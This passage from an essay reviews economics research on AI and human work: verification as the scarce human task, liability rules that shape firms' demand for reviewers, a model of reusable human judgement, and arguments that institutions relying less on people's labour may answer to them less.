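Catalini and colleagues are more hopeful about the work itself. They expect checking AI to become the scarce human task, for a reason similar to Baumol's. Automating a task gets cheaper as compute does, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and on how long its consequences take to appear. People adopted chatbots, image generators and short pieces of AI-written code first because they could check the output in seconds. As AI takes on longer and riskier work, verification becomes the bottleneck, and the best pay goes to people who can certify the output and accept liability if it is wrong.

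Scarce verifiers can charge more, but firms don't have to hire them. Suppose a decision is worth $30 to a firm, and a review costs $20 and catches every error. One decision in a hundred is wrong and costs somebody $5,000, so the average harm is $50 per decision. If the firm has to pay for only a tenth of the harm, it makes $25 without a review and $10 with one, so it will skip the review. If it has to pay for all of the harm, it loses $20 without a review and makes $10 with one, so it will buy the review. The firm's demand for verifiers therefore depends almost entirely on the liability rule.

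Catalini and colleagues expect the economy to drift toward unverified AI, because using it can be profitable for each firm while the risks fall on everyone else. They also call the present human-in-the-loop arrangement unstable, because it reduces the supply of people who can verify AI's work. Junior staff learn judgement by doing the routine work that AI now takes over, and senior experts turn their own knowledge into training data for their replacements. Firms would end up with people setting goals, machines doing the work, and a small, overstretched group of people approving the results. The paper proposes public investment in verification and training, and liability rules that make firms pay for the risks they create.

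### When a review becomes training data

Experts who turn their judgement into data are also central to a model by Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, though they draw a more cheerful conclusion. They study "structured" human work, such as grading AI output, writing scoring guides, auditing and handling exceptions. This work adds to a stock of AI capability that firms can use again and again. The stock also wears out, because tasks, rules and software change. In the long run, the share of workers who maintain it is

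s = γδ / (γδ + (1−α)(r+δ))

where γ is the percentage by which productivity rises when the stock grows by 1 per cent, δ is the share of the stock that goes out of date each year, α is capital's share of income and r is the discount rate. At the midpoints of the paper's ranges (γ = 0.05, δ = 0.165, α = 0.365 and r = 0.04), the share is 6.0 per cent. Across 200,000 random draws from those ranges, the average was 5.85 per cent. Since the share stays above zero whenever the stock wears out, Ansari and colleagues conclude that there will always be such work.

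The formula can also give gloomier results. If only 1 per cent of the stock went out of date each year, the share would fall to 1.6 per cent, and if nothing did, it would be zero. At these values, the share could not exceed about 7 per cent however fast the world changed. The model also assumes that only people can do the maintenance, which is the point in dispute. Ansari and colleagues cite their own platform's data on this kind of online work, so they may have an interest in its future.

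The model is most useful for treating reviewing as work that can be recorded and reused. Catalini and colleagues treat a check mainly as something people must perform afresh each time, like Baumol's horn quintet. A recorded judgement is more like a concert broadcast, which reaches far more listeners per hour of playing. An official who corrects 500 benefit decisions this year may train the software to avoid those mistakes next year, so the agency will need fewer reviewers until the rules change. That is good for claimants, at least while the recorded judgements are sound. But the person who wrote the scoring guide may have left by the time it is used to decide a case, and so can't reconsider it for a claimant whose circumstances nobody foresaw.

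### Institutions that need people's labour

People can restrain institutions without reviewing their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish deliberate control, such as voting, from the influence people have because institutions can't function without their work. A government that needs skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers has reasons to build schools and extend political rights, even if its rulers would prefer not to. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less. They tax them less, hear less from them, and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Kulveit and colleagues fear that profits from AI could put many more governments in that position.

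Formal checks such as elections and oversight boards might continue, but the boards might struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy, and any review of those systems might depend on more AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is open to doubt, since the economies and states that AI is supposed to erode also pay for its chips and power stations. Norway grew rich on oil after 1969 and remained a democracy, which is a reason to doubt the comparison with oil states. But it had strong democratic institutions before the oil, and it still taxes its workers heavily.

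Jobs that survive through cost disease would only partly preserve this need for people. For example, a public hospital nurse who earns 40,000 euros and pays 37 per cent in tax returns 14,800 euros to the treasury, but the treasury first had to pay the 40,000. If that money comes from taxes on AI profits, the state depends on the owners of AI for revenue, and the nurse depends on the state. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about redistribution, which can protect people's incomes while giving the government more power over them.

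Workers' economic leverage depends on which growth model is right. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, a few human tasks limit the output of everything else, so the people who do them could bring the economy to a halt. In Restrepo's model, machines take over all such bottlenecks and people do only accessory work, which growth doesn't need. Jobs that last because customers prefer a person are mostly accessory. A nurses' strike would hurt patients and alarm voters, which matters a lot while elections decide who governs, but factories and data centres would keep running and the government would still collect taxes.

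People's ability to refuse an order depends on where they work. Suppose that an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 1,000 officials and police officers, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it, independently of the others. Someone almost certainly will. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only ten people, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Real officials influence one another, and in the Robodebt case senior ones kept quiet about legal problems they knew of, so even a large staff does not guarantee that anyone will refuse or report an order. In this example, requiring 300 people to take part in carrying out the order would raise the chance from about 10 to about 95 per cent, while hiring 100,000 more care assistants would not change it.
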